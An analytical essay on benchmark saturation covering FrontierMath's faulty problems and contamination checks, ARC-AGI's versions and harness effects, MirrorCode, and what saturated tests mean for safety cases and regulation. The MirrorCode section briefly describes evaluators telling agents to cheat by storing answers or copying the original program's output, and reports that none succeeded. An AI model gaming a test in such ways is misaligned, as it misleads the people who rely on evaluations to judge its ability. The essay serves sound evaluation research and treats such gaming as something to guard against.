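The faulty problems may also explain much of what Burnham saw in October 2025. No model had solved 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. Nobody has shown that these are mostly the same problems. If they are, models had between them already solved nearly all the sound problems, and GPT-5's hundred extra attempts failed because the answers it had to match were wrong. Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026, but if models failed every faulty problem, none could have scored much above 57% on the old version.

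On Tier 4, the correction explains part of the rise from 38% in March to 88% in June. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI removed 7 and corrected 12, which leaves 29 without known faults. If the 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were all among those 29, it solved 62% of them and would presumably have scored about the same on the corrected set. In that case, the correction accounts for 24 of the 50 percentage points, and better models account for the other 26.

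The starting point hardly changes, since by the same reasoning o4-mini's three solutions would give it about 10% in July 2025 instead of 6%. The counts of solved problems also give a minimum for how much was really new. Models had solved 20 of the Tier 4 problems at least once by March 2026, and all 41 private problems in the corrected set by September, so at least 21 were first solved after March. Even if those include all 12 corrected problems, at least nine had no known fault and had not been solved by any earlier model.

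### Did OpenAI's access matter?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to most of it. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps the remaining solutions private, which allows a direct test for contamination.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. If leaked solutions caused the whole difference, the model would have scored 42% overall without them, instead of 50%. But the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On Tier 4, the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI doesn't have and only 25% of the others. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the figures were 50% and 18%. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier for models.

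Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, and its developer, Anthropic, has no access to the private problems. This is stronger evidence that models can do well without access, though access may have added a few points to some of OpenAI's scores.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems give the best check on whether the ability is real, because no answer exists for a model to have seen. In January 2026, Epoch AI began a collection of them called FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem must interest mathematicians in its own right and have a solution that a computer can verify. GPT-5.4 Pro, which had just set the records on the ordinary tiers, solved none of them. It made some new observations about one problem, but the problem's contributor had anticipated observations of that kind and thought them fairly uninteresting.

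That changed within months, and by July Epoch AI wrote that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example was an OpenAI model's 18-page proof resolving the unit distance problem, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about distances between points in the plane.

Companies choose which successes to announce, so such results don't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test meant to measure this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 unsolved ones for their importance and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

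GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The difference is small, but luck doesn't explain Astra's two solutions, because it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and other versions of the harness, Astra solved three more, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. It failed on the remaining 63, most of which it attempted two to five times.

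Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 but then solved no Erdős problems. The results differ so much partly because the person who writes a Tier 4 problem already knows how to solve it, whereas many mathematicians may have tried and failed to solve an Erdős problem that Bloom considers important. The Erdős benchmark also requires a complete proof in Lean, which can be a large project in itself. The Lean proof for the unit distance problem came to 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to build up a deep result that the written proof could cite. So a model might solve one of the 68 problems in ordinary mathematical prose and still score zero.

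OpenAI has also published results that it selected itself. In August 2026 it announced ten Astra results on open problems, with Lean proofs, though none had yet been peer reviewed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Caution is justified because in October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

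Mathematicians' use of AI is consistent with these results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to mention it. Still, the ability FrontierMath measured turned out to be useful outside the test, even if a score near 100% on Tier 4 greatly overstates how often AI can settle an important open question.

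### An easier test or faster progress?

The sudden rise in Tier 4 scores doesn't require a sudden jump in general capability. The best ECI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra, which is close to the trend since 2024. On a benchmark with a slope of about 0.35, that 16-point gain is enough to raise the score from GPT-5 Pro's 13% to Astra's 97.6%. After adjusting for the faulty problems, a slope of about 0.3 is enough. Astra is somewhat stronger in mathematics than overall, scoring 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the index, and somewhat weaker in software engineering, scoring 164.

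Tao's remark lets us roughly divide the explanation for Tiers 1–3 between an easy test and fast progress, but only if we assume numbers he didn't give. We assume that "several years" meant three and that resisting AI meant keeping its score below 50%. The best model when FrontierMath appeared had an ECI of about 137. At the usual pre-2024 pace of 8.3 points a year, the best model would have reached 162 three years later, so the remark implies a difficulty of 162.

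Published FrontierMath scores reached 50% in March 2026, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was about 158. At the earlier pace of progress, the best score would have been 148. However, if models failed every faulty problem, then GPT-5's 29% meant it had solved half of the sound problems, and models had reached the 50% mark by August 2025.

| | Published scores | If models failed every faulty problem |
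|---|---|---|
| Half solved | March 2026 | August 2025 |
| Best ECI at that time | 158 | 150 |
| Capability above expectation | 10 points | 7 points |
| Difficulty below expectation | 4 points | 12 points |
| Share due to faster progress | 71% | 37% |

Models probably matched the recorded answers to some faulty problems, so the correct figure should lie between the two columns, with faster progress explaining about half of the surprise. Taking "several years" to mean five would lower the shares to about 33% and 20%. The calculation also compares progress with the trend before 2024. Someone who had already allowed for the faster pace of the reasoning models would have to attribute the whole surprise to the test.

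The problems were easier for AI than the mathematicians supposed because they relied less on abilities it lacked. A model could draw on a huge literature, try many calculations and submit a number without a proof. Tao and the others still seem to have been right about how much expertise people needed to solve them.

### What ARC-AGI was meant to test

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a system can gain that skill from enough training data, and proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC's tasks are therefore meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In each one, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Solving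 them requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC-AGI. This remained nearly true of language models for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. But in the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. All the entries together solved 49%, which exposed a weakness in the test, because about half of the tasks could be solved by a method that has little to do with learning efficiently.

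### The first version and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, within the agreed spending limit. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI told ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the test, that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training and the hidden ones are different, but the training meant that the format was no longer new to o3.

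Chollet still called the result a surprising and important step change, and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier language models couldn't. He didn't consider it AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. He also pointed out that a combination of low-compute contest entries could by then reach 81%, so the first version had little room left to measure improvement even without o3. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting.

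General progress roughly explains how quickly models beat ARC-AGI. By Epoch AI's estimates of the test's difficulty and slope, a model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI of 130 should score about 4% and one with GPT-5's ECI of 150 should score 72%, and the two were released only 14 months apart. The estimates rest partly on ARC-AGI scores, so their agreement with the actual results isn't independent evidence, but the curve is no steeper than on many other benchmarks. Most of the sudden rise therefore seems to reflect the arrival of reasoning models, though the brute-force tasks, practice on the public set and heavy spending made it look larger. The test had lasted five years, so it was beaten early only relative to an extrapolation from the 5% score of mid-2024.

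### The second version and training on puzzles

Chollet had already been working on a harder version. In his report on o3, he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it even with heavy computation, while a smart person could score above 95% without training. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 after removing tasks that brute force could solve, and the released o3 scored about 3%, in line with his prediction. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, but the average person in ARC Prize's tests scored 60%, so the tasks were harder for people than his prediction implied.

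Models took less than a year to reach a high score on the second version of ARC-AGI. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that uses far more computation on each question, scored 84.6%. If the ECI grew by 15 points a year, it rose by about 12.5 points in the ten months between the two results. On a test with the first version's slope of 0.21, that would raise a score from 3% to about 30%. Either the second version had a much steeper curve, or models had improved in a way that the ECI doesn't measure.

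ARC Prize had found evidence of such a gain in December 2025. Its prompts give the grids as numbers and never mention ARC or colours, yet an earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's display colours to refer to the numbers in its written reasoning. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training, though not necessarily the hidden tasks. ARC Prize regarded this as a new form of overfitting, in which a model is trained on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer new to it, and said it didn't know how much this helped.

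A developer might train a model on tasks like those in a hidden test without meaning to. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that it's hard to know whether a model has generalised or whether "someone in the lab happened to buy" a training environment resembling the test. Companies now train models on very large collections of such environments, and test designers' ideas are seldom unique. This is a modest problem for a mathematics benchmark, since practising mathematics makes a model better at it. It's more serious for ARC-AGI, which is meant to present tasks nobody has practised.

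I can't quantify the split for ARC-AGI-2 without knowing its slope, but practice on ARC-like puzzles and heavy computation probably explain more of why it was beaten than they did for ARC-AGI-1.

### Version 3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by exploring, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. Scores also depend on how many actions the player needs, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

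When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
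| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what they carry over between the many requests they send the model during a game. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model has written. If the notes omit a detail that matters 50 turns later, the model has to rediscover it. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. It uses features that OpenAI offers to every developer.

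Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens.

A benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on the harness. In the logistic model, changing the harness while keeping the AI model fixed has the same effect as changing the difficulty. If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 0.3, the rise from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort would correspond to about 12 ECI points, or ten months of progress. This figure is rough because 98.6% is so close to the ceiling. But two people using different harnesses could easily give difficulties for ARC-AGI-3 that differ by most of a year of progress,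 even if they agree on how capable every model is.

Mixing up the harnesses also exaggerates progress. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, and many reports compared that with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had done so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

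ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter score better indicates what a customer could do with Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### What explains the fall of version 3?

ARC Prize's designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. With the adapter, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the typical successful human player. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. The designers had therefore misjudged what would stay hard for AI, whether or not they had also misjudged how fast it would improve.

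I know of no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra specifically for these games, though anyone can play the public ones and could build others like them. Astra's notes suggest that it did learn as it played. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one that predicted how patrolling guards would move. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, in an account that Chollet reviewed.

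Other measures rose much less. Astra's ECI is only about 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a test with a slope of 0.3, a 4-point ECI gain would raise Sol's score from 7.8% to about 22%, so general progress would explain roughly 14 of the 55 percentage points between the two models on the Standard harness. The Next Web reports that Astra only matched Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index at launch and did worse on some tests, including long-context reasoning. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a clear improvement on simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Those projects also require keeping track of a lot over many steps, which may be the ability that improved most.

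However, the slope may be much steeper than 0.3. If models tend to grasp a game either fully or not at all, and ARC Prize chose games of similar difficulty, models would start solving many of them at about the same time. General progress could explain the whole rise if the slope were about 0.75. But that is far above the slopes of the other benchmarks discussed here, so I think most of the rise more likely came from a specific improvement at this kind of task.

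Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the harness and involved no progress in the model. Claude Opus 5 also gained a lot from a different harness. It scored 30.2% on the Standard harness but cleared every level with one that Nvidia built, The Next Web reports. Much of version 3's difficulty for AI apparently came from having to play a long game from one's own notes, and less than the designers thought came from having to work out unfamiliar rules. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and the models of March 2026 with their own developers' memory features would show how much less. If they also scored above 90%, that would mean the games were within AI's reach when ARC Prize released them.

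## Is an early-beaten benchmark a success or a failure?

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. AI models could already do part of the benchmark before its release. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggested that this was a win. A researcher at METR, which funded and helped build the benchmark, called it unfortunate. Both views are reasonable because Burnham and METR wanted different things from the test.

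### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode has 25 target programs, including small Unix utilities, compression tools and programming language interpreters, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. For each one, the model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program, which it can run on any input but whose code it can't see. It must then write its own program that produces exactly the same output. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code.

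Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of them from the model, which could otherwise pass by storing a table of the right answers. Before scoring the model's code, evaluators move it to a separate environment without the original program, so that it can't run the program and copy the output. As a further check, Epoch AI told AI agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

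Tom Adamczewski chose this kind of task because he could make it harder just by picking a larger program. When he spoke on Epoch AI's podcast, the largest programs he had prepared had roughly 100,000 lines of code. He thought he could go as far as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions.

### Partly beaten before release

Epoch AI published preliminary results in April 2026, eleven weeks before the launch. According to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), which relayed the results, Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands.

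By the launch in June, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 could do this in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the model was about 6 to 49 times as fast. The range is wide because the human time is a guess.

Opus 4.7 failed under the benchmark's rule that a solution must pass every test. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 out of 2,001. The test they missed concerns a rarely used command for date annotations, and Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect. A rule this strict can make a benchmark look far from beaten even when models do nearly all of the work. A model with a 99.95% chance of passing each of 2,000 tests would pass all of them only 37% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

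The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported launch scores on MirrorCode of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models reliably solved the small programs but solved none of the large ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gave a more generous count, in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. MirrorCode was therefore 56%, 68% or 84% beaten, depending on whether one counts the best model's score, any perfect run or any nearly perfect one.

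The large programs went unsolved for longer than Adamczewski expected. On the podcast, recorded before the launch, his best guess was that models with enough tokens could do everything up to about 100,000 lines. In April Epoch AI had also thought it plausible that Opus 4.6 would rebuild Pkl, a programming language of about that size, on a larger budget. But no model had solved a large program by the launch, even though one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The builders, who had underestimated models on the small programs, seem to have been too optimistic about the large ones, though models might still solve those with an even bigger budget.

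Models have probably seen the code of these programs in training, since all the programs are open source. Epoch AI checked for signs that models remembered the code. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to remember. But this comparison can't show how much memory helped, because famous programs may be both easier to remember and harder to rebuild. Epoch AI accepts that memory may have raised the scores, but expects the ability to carry over to unseen code. Testing models on programs with unpublished source code would check that more directly.

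The current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, presumably because good models solve nearly all of them. It uses 15 medium and large programs, and models must write each one in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Epoch AI gives a model three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Scores on this version are not comparable with the launch figures. Epoch AI says models have not fully solved the benchmark.

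### A fact in place of a vague impression

Burnham argued on Epoch AI's podcast that even a test that models pass completely on the day it is released is valuable. Such a result is "a little disappointing", he said, but it greatly reduces uncertainty about what the general feeling of fast progress means in numbers. Programmers could tell from daily use that coding agents had improved, but not whether an agent could rebuild a 16,000-line program by itself, or whether this would cost $250 or $25,000.

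Information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message, can make this argument more precise. An outcome that had probability *p* beforehand carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. If MirrorCode's builders had given models a 20% chance of rebuilding gotree, the models' success would have carried 2.3 bits, and a failure would have carried 0.3. By this measure, the builders would learn far more from a surprising pass than from the failure they expected. When everyone is sure that models will fail a test, a failure carries almost no information.

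A test that the newest model passes can also measure past progress. If companies still offer older models, evaluators can run them on the test and see where each one fails. Clark quotes MirrorCode's builders as reporting rapid improvement from one model to the next.

Burnham also thinks the result matters in itself, because it shows roughly how large a program AI can build from a precise specification. This is useful to companies that employ software engineers and to researchers who want to know how much AI development AI could do by itself, even if MirrorCode doesn't measure any broader ability.

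Akhtar and colleagues make a related argument in their study of 60 benchmarks. They call saturation neutral. If a test is valid, its saturation can mean that AI has mastered the task. Saturation is a problem only when models still have important weaknesses that the test can no longer detect.

They found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but this doesn't mean that AI has mastered 29 tasks. Their index is

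*S* = exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided by the standard error of that gap. When the gap is small compared with the noise, *R* is close to 0 and *S* is close to 1. They count 0.7 or more as high. To stop huge tests from dominating, they calculate the error as if a test with *n* items had only √*n*.

On the 200-item contract-law test, scores of 92% for the best model and 90% for the fifth would give an index of 0.97. Scores of 32% and 30% would give 0.99, even though the models would be failing about two thirds of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore those that no longer rank the best models well, for whatever reason. Many may also not be valid tests, since they found documented quality problems, such as leaked items or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60.

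### A test that expires too soon

The podcast's host presented the pessimists' argument to Burnham and Adamczewski, which is that a good benchmark can now cost millions of dollars, and a team may spend six months writing tasks and find that models can do them all by the time it finishes.

This can easily happen even when AI improves at a steady pace. Suppose a team chooses tasks on which today's best model scores 10% and then takes six months to build the test. If the test has a slope of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the best model will score 50% at launch and 90% six months later, when the test will barely separate the leading models. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old already had a high saturation index.

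The information argument also supports the pessimists once the surprise is over. If the next model is 99% certain to pass a test, a pass gives only about 0.01 bits of information. The builders learned a lot from the first success but can't learn much from repeating it. This is a problem for anyone tracking AI from one model to the next, because they need repeated measurements.

METR funded and developed the MirrorCode benchmark jointly with Epoch AI (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The best models were outgrowing METR's existing tasks, so it wanted longer ones. A METR researcher later wrote that MirrorCode had two drawbacks for this purpose: its tasks resembled METR's existing ones less than the organisation had hoped, and models seemed to have partly saturated it during development.

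Both drawbacks matter for a time horizon. A model that can rebuild a program that would take a human several weeks, with an exact specification to check against, may manage much less when the goal is vague. Adding MirrorCode to METR's tasks could therefore make horizons jump even if models hadn't improved. Tasks that the best models already solve also can't show the limit of what those models can do. The guessed human times are another problem, because seventeen weeks is 8.5 times as long as two. That is about three doublings, or a year of progress at four months per doubling.

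Burnham replies to the pessimists that AI has made such jumps before. Around the time of GPT-4, models beat many of the simple language tests. Reasoning models later beat several mathematics tests. Both times, people found harder tests. He thinks the success of coding agents has left evaluators shell-shocked, and that there are still many tasks AI plainly can't do.

Burnham's examples show that builders can replace a beaten test, but not that they can do it before people need the replacement. Adamczewski, who also expects benchmarks to survive, accepts that the world would be much worse off if models had saturated every one of them. He thinks the only unsaturated test would then be extremely valuable. Burnham recommends recording tasks that AI fails today so that evaluators can recognise the next jump, which they can't do with a test that every current model passes.

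### What a perfect score leaves open

A beaten test sets a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Suppose a test has 30 equally difficult tasks and a slope of 0.3. The table shows how likely models of different strength are to solve all 30, assuming success on each task is independent of the others.

| Capability above the test's difficulty | Chance of solving all 30 tasks |
|---|---|
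| 7.5 points | 5% |
| 15 points | 72% |
| 25 points | 98% |
| 40 points | over 99.9% |

If a model solves every task, its capability is very probably more than 7.5 points above the test's difficulty. But the result hardly distinguishes a model 25 points above from one 40 points above, even though that gap is a year of progress at 15 points a year. If a model fails every task, the evaluator learns only that its capability is well below the test's difficulty. Only a mixture of successes and failures bounds capability on both sides.

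Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode as a way to better measure the limits of AI's ability to code on its own. By that standard, the benchmark still worked at launch. Models could rebuild a 16,000-line program almost perfectly but couldn't finish any of the large ones, so their limit lay between those sizes, to the extent that size alone determines how hard a program is to rebuild. If models had solved the large programs too, the results would have been impressive but wouldn't have shown where the limit was.

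The two bounds also depend on different assumptions. A pass is good evidence of ability unless the model had seen the answer or used a shortcut, or the test was faulty, while a failure is good evidence of inability only if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance. Opus 4.6 was still making progress on the harder MirrorCode programs in April when it ran out of tokens, so its failure didn't show that it couldn't rebuild them. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would also have stopped the 19-day run before it finished. Evaluators can therefore set an upper bound too low even when models are far from saturating the test.

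For many purposes, a lower bound on what models can do is enough. If a company wants to know whether AI can rebuild its old 16,000-line program, a success on a similar program is enough evidence, even if the test doesn't show whether models could rebuild one ten times as large.

### Showing that a dangerous ability is absent

A developer who wants to show that a model can't help someone break into computer networks needs an upper bound on the model's hacking ability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The simplest kind argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, using its failure on tests of that ability as evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a benchmark loses its value for safety cases once it can no longer distinguish between models.

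Leading models have reached the maximum score on at least one cybersecurity test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench and lists it among the model's achievements, next to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. A perfect score is good news for a customer who wants to find weaknesses in its own software, but someone judging how dangerous the model is can no longer use ExploitBench to measure how far the ability extends. A successor could be much better at attacking computers and still score 100%.

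A developer can respond by assuming that the model has the ability and relying on safeguards instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such a release. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

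This argument requires evidence that the safeguards hold when people try to get around them, not a test that the model fails. A saturated capability test does little harm here because the developer has already assumed the worst result it could have shown.

The developer still needs to know how much more dangerous the model could be. Safeguards that are good enough for a model that slightly helps an attacker may be too weak for one that could carry out the whole attack. If a company's policy requires stricter protection above some level of ability, and the hardest test lies below that level, a perfect score can't show whether the model has crossed it. The company then has to find a harder test or treat the level as crossed, which may mean restricting a harmless model. The problem is more serious for companies that publish a model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards, so the safety case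 depends much more on the model lacking the ability.

Regulators would have similar trouble if they wrote particular benchmarks into a rule. Suppose a rule requires an outside audit of any model that scores above 80% on a named cybersecurity test. When the rule takes effect, it covers only the two most capable models. Two years later nearly every new model scores 98%, and the auditors can't tell from the scores which models to examine first.

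A rule that compares new models with existing ones could fail more dangerously. It might exempt a model from the audit if it does no better on the named test than models already on sale. Once the test is saturated, a far more dangerous model could score the same 98% as its predecessors and be exempted, and nobody could tell from the scores that the rule had failed.

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Regulators could do the same by writing a rule that sets the conditions a test must meet, such as the best model scoring below 70%, and lets an expert body choose the tests. Such a rule would last longer, but companies would find it harder to predict its requirements, and scores from different years would be harder to compare.

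### What can solved items still reveal?

Evaluators may still learn something from a saturated test by looking at how models solve the items. Of two students who both score 100%, one may have gone straight to the answers while the other blundered into them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether such differences reveal which of two AI models is stronger.

The researchers simulated saturation with existing models and benchmarks. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used models from one half-year to predict the capability of those from the next. They treated an item as saturated if the three best older models had all solved it. For those items, they kept only the records of the newer models' successful attempts, including their reasoning and tool use. They used the harder items only to measure the newer models' actual capability.

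The most accurate method had a language model compare two records at a time and judge which came from the stronger model. The table shows the mean squared error (lower is better) of this method and of a baseline that gives every new model the average capability of the older ones.

| Subject | Baseline | Comparing pairs of records |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
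| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

Across all four subjects, the comparisons cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3, so the typical miss shrank by a factor of only about 2.3. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores that new models are usually better than old ones. Extending the recent trend would probably have beaten it too.

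Encouragingly, the method worked in cybersecurity, where safety cases need it. Its accuracy also didn't fall as the new models moved further ahead of the old ones. Other methods, such as scoring each record on its own or measuring features like its length, were less accurate.

Companies often don't publish their models' full reasoning, which could make the method harder to use. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the records, the error in coding, cybersecurity and science became three to four times as large. But comparing pairs of coding records still beat the baseline every time for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose reasoning was hidden.

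The method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared. In mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from early 2025 and 6.20 for five reasoning models from the same months. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the capability scale. If that scale has the usual slope of 1, these models solved items 89% to 95% of the time when the method predicted 50%.

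This error is especially serious for a safety case because the method underestimated models just when a new way of training had made them much stronger, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Evaluators could use the method to flag a model that looks unusually strong, but a low estimate wouldn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Tests that AI still fails are a better source of upper bounds, and some exist even for the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a new test, InnovationEval, which suggest that it can't. But these failures put an upper bound only on what AI can do in that kind of work. A model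 that can't replace a researcher may still be able to break into a network, so a developer who wants to rule that out needs a cybersecurity test that the model fails.

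## How hard should a benchmark be?

Harder tests are useful to developers who want evidence that a model lacks an ability, which requires a test the model fails, and to designers who want a test that models will keep failing for years. But a very hard test measures today's models badly, and making a test that hard often introduces other flaws, from wrong answer keys to tasks that nobody needs done.

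### Which items tell the most?

Item response theory gives a formula for how much one item helps in estimating a model's capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, state it as

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

where *P* is the chance that the model solves the item and *a* is how sharply that chance rises with capability. The information *I* is largest when *P* is 50%. If the model is almost certain to pass or fail, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the result.

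Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated capability is roughly 1/√(total information). With 100 equal items and *a* = 1, the standard error is 0.20 for a model that scores 50%, 0.46 for one that scores 95% and 0.71 for one that scores 2%. To measure the 2% model as precisely as the 50% model, the designer would need about 1,280 items. Even 0.71 understates the uncertainty, because a model that solves 2% of items on average will solve none of the 100 about one time in eight, and a score of zero puts no lower limit on its capability.

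A designer can accept less precision today to get more later. Suppose *a* is 0.3 per ECI point for every item and the best model improves by 15 points a year. The table gives the standard error for the best model, in ECI points, on four tests of 100 items each.

| Difficulty of the items | At launch | After 8 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All level with the best model at launch | 0.7 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
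| All 10 points above it | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All 20 points above it | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 20 points above it | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

An error of 6.7 points equals more than five months of progress, so the hardest test is nearly useless for comparing models at launch. The spread test is never the most precise of the four, but it stays usable throughout. It would need three times as many items to match the first test's precision at launch.

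Evaluators can test a model on a small part of a large collection of items. They start with a rough estimate of the model's ability, give it the most informative item at that level, update the estimate and repeat. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on several safety benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way could replace the whole test. With this method, a test that covers a wide range of difficulty takes less work to run, but someone still has to write and check all the items.

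### A test on which every model scored zero

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives models a task much like MirrorCode's, with 200 programs to rebuild. The originals range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. Ofir Press, who worked on ProgramBench and co-created SWE-bench, advises designers to make benchmarks extremely hard.

None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt a single program, so the main score couldn't rank them. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted the programs on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 3.0% of programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six on none. The top two differ by one program out of 200. The average share of tests passed separates the models better, but Yang and colleagues warn that it is only good for comparing models, because a single failed test can reveal a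 fundamental flaw.

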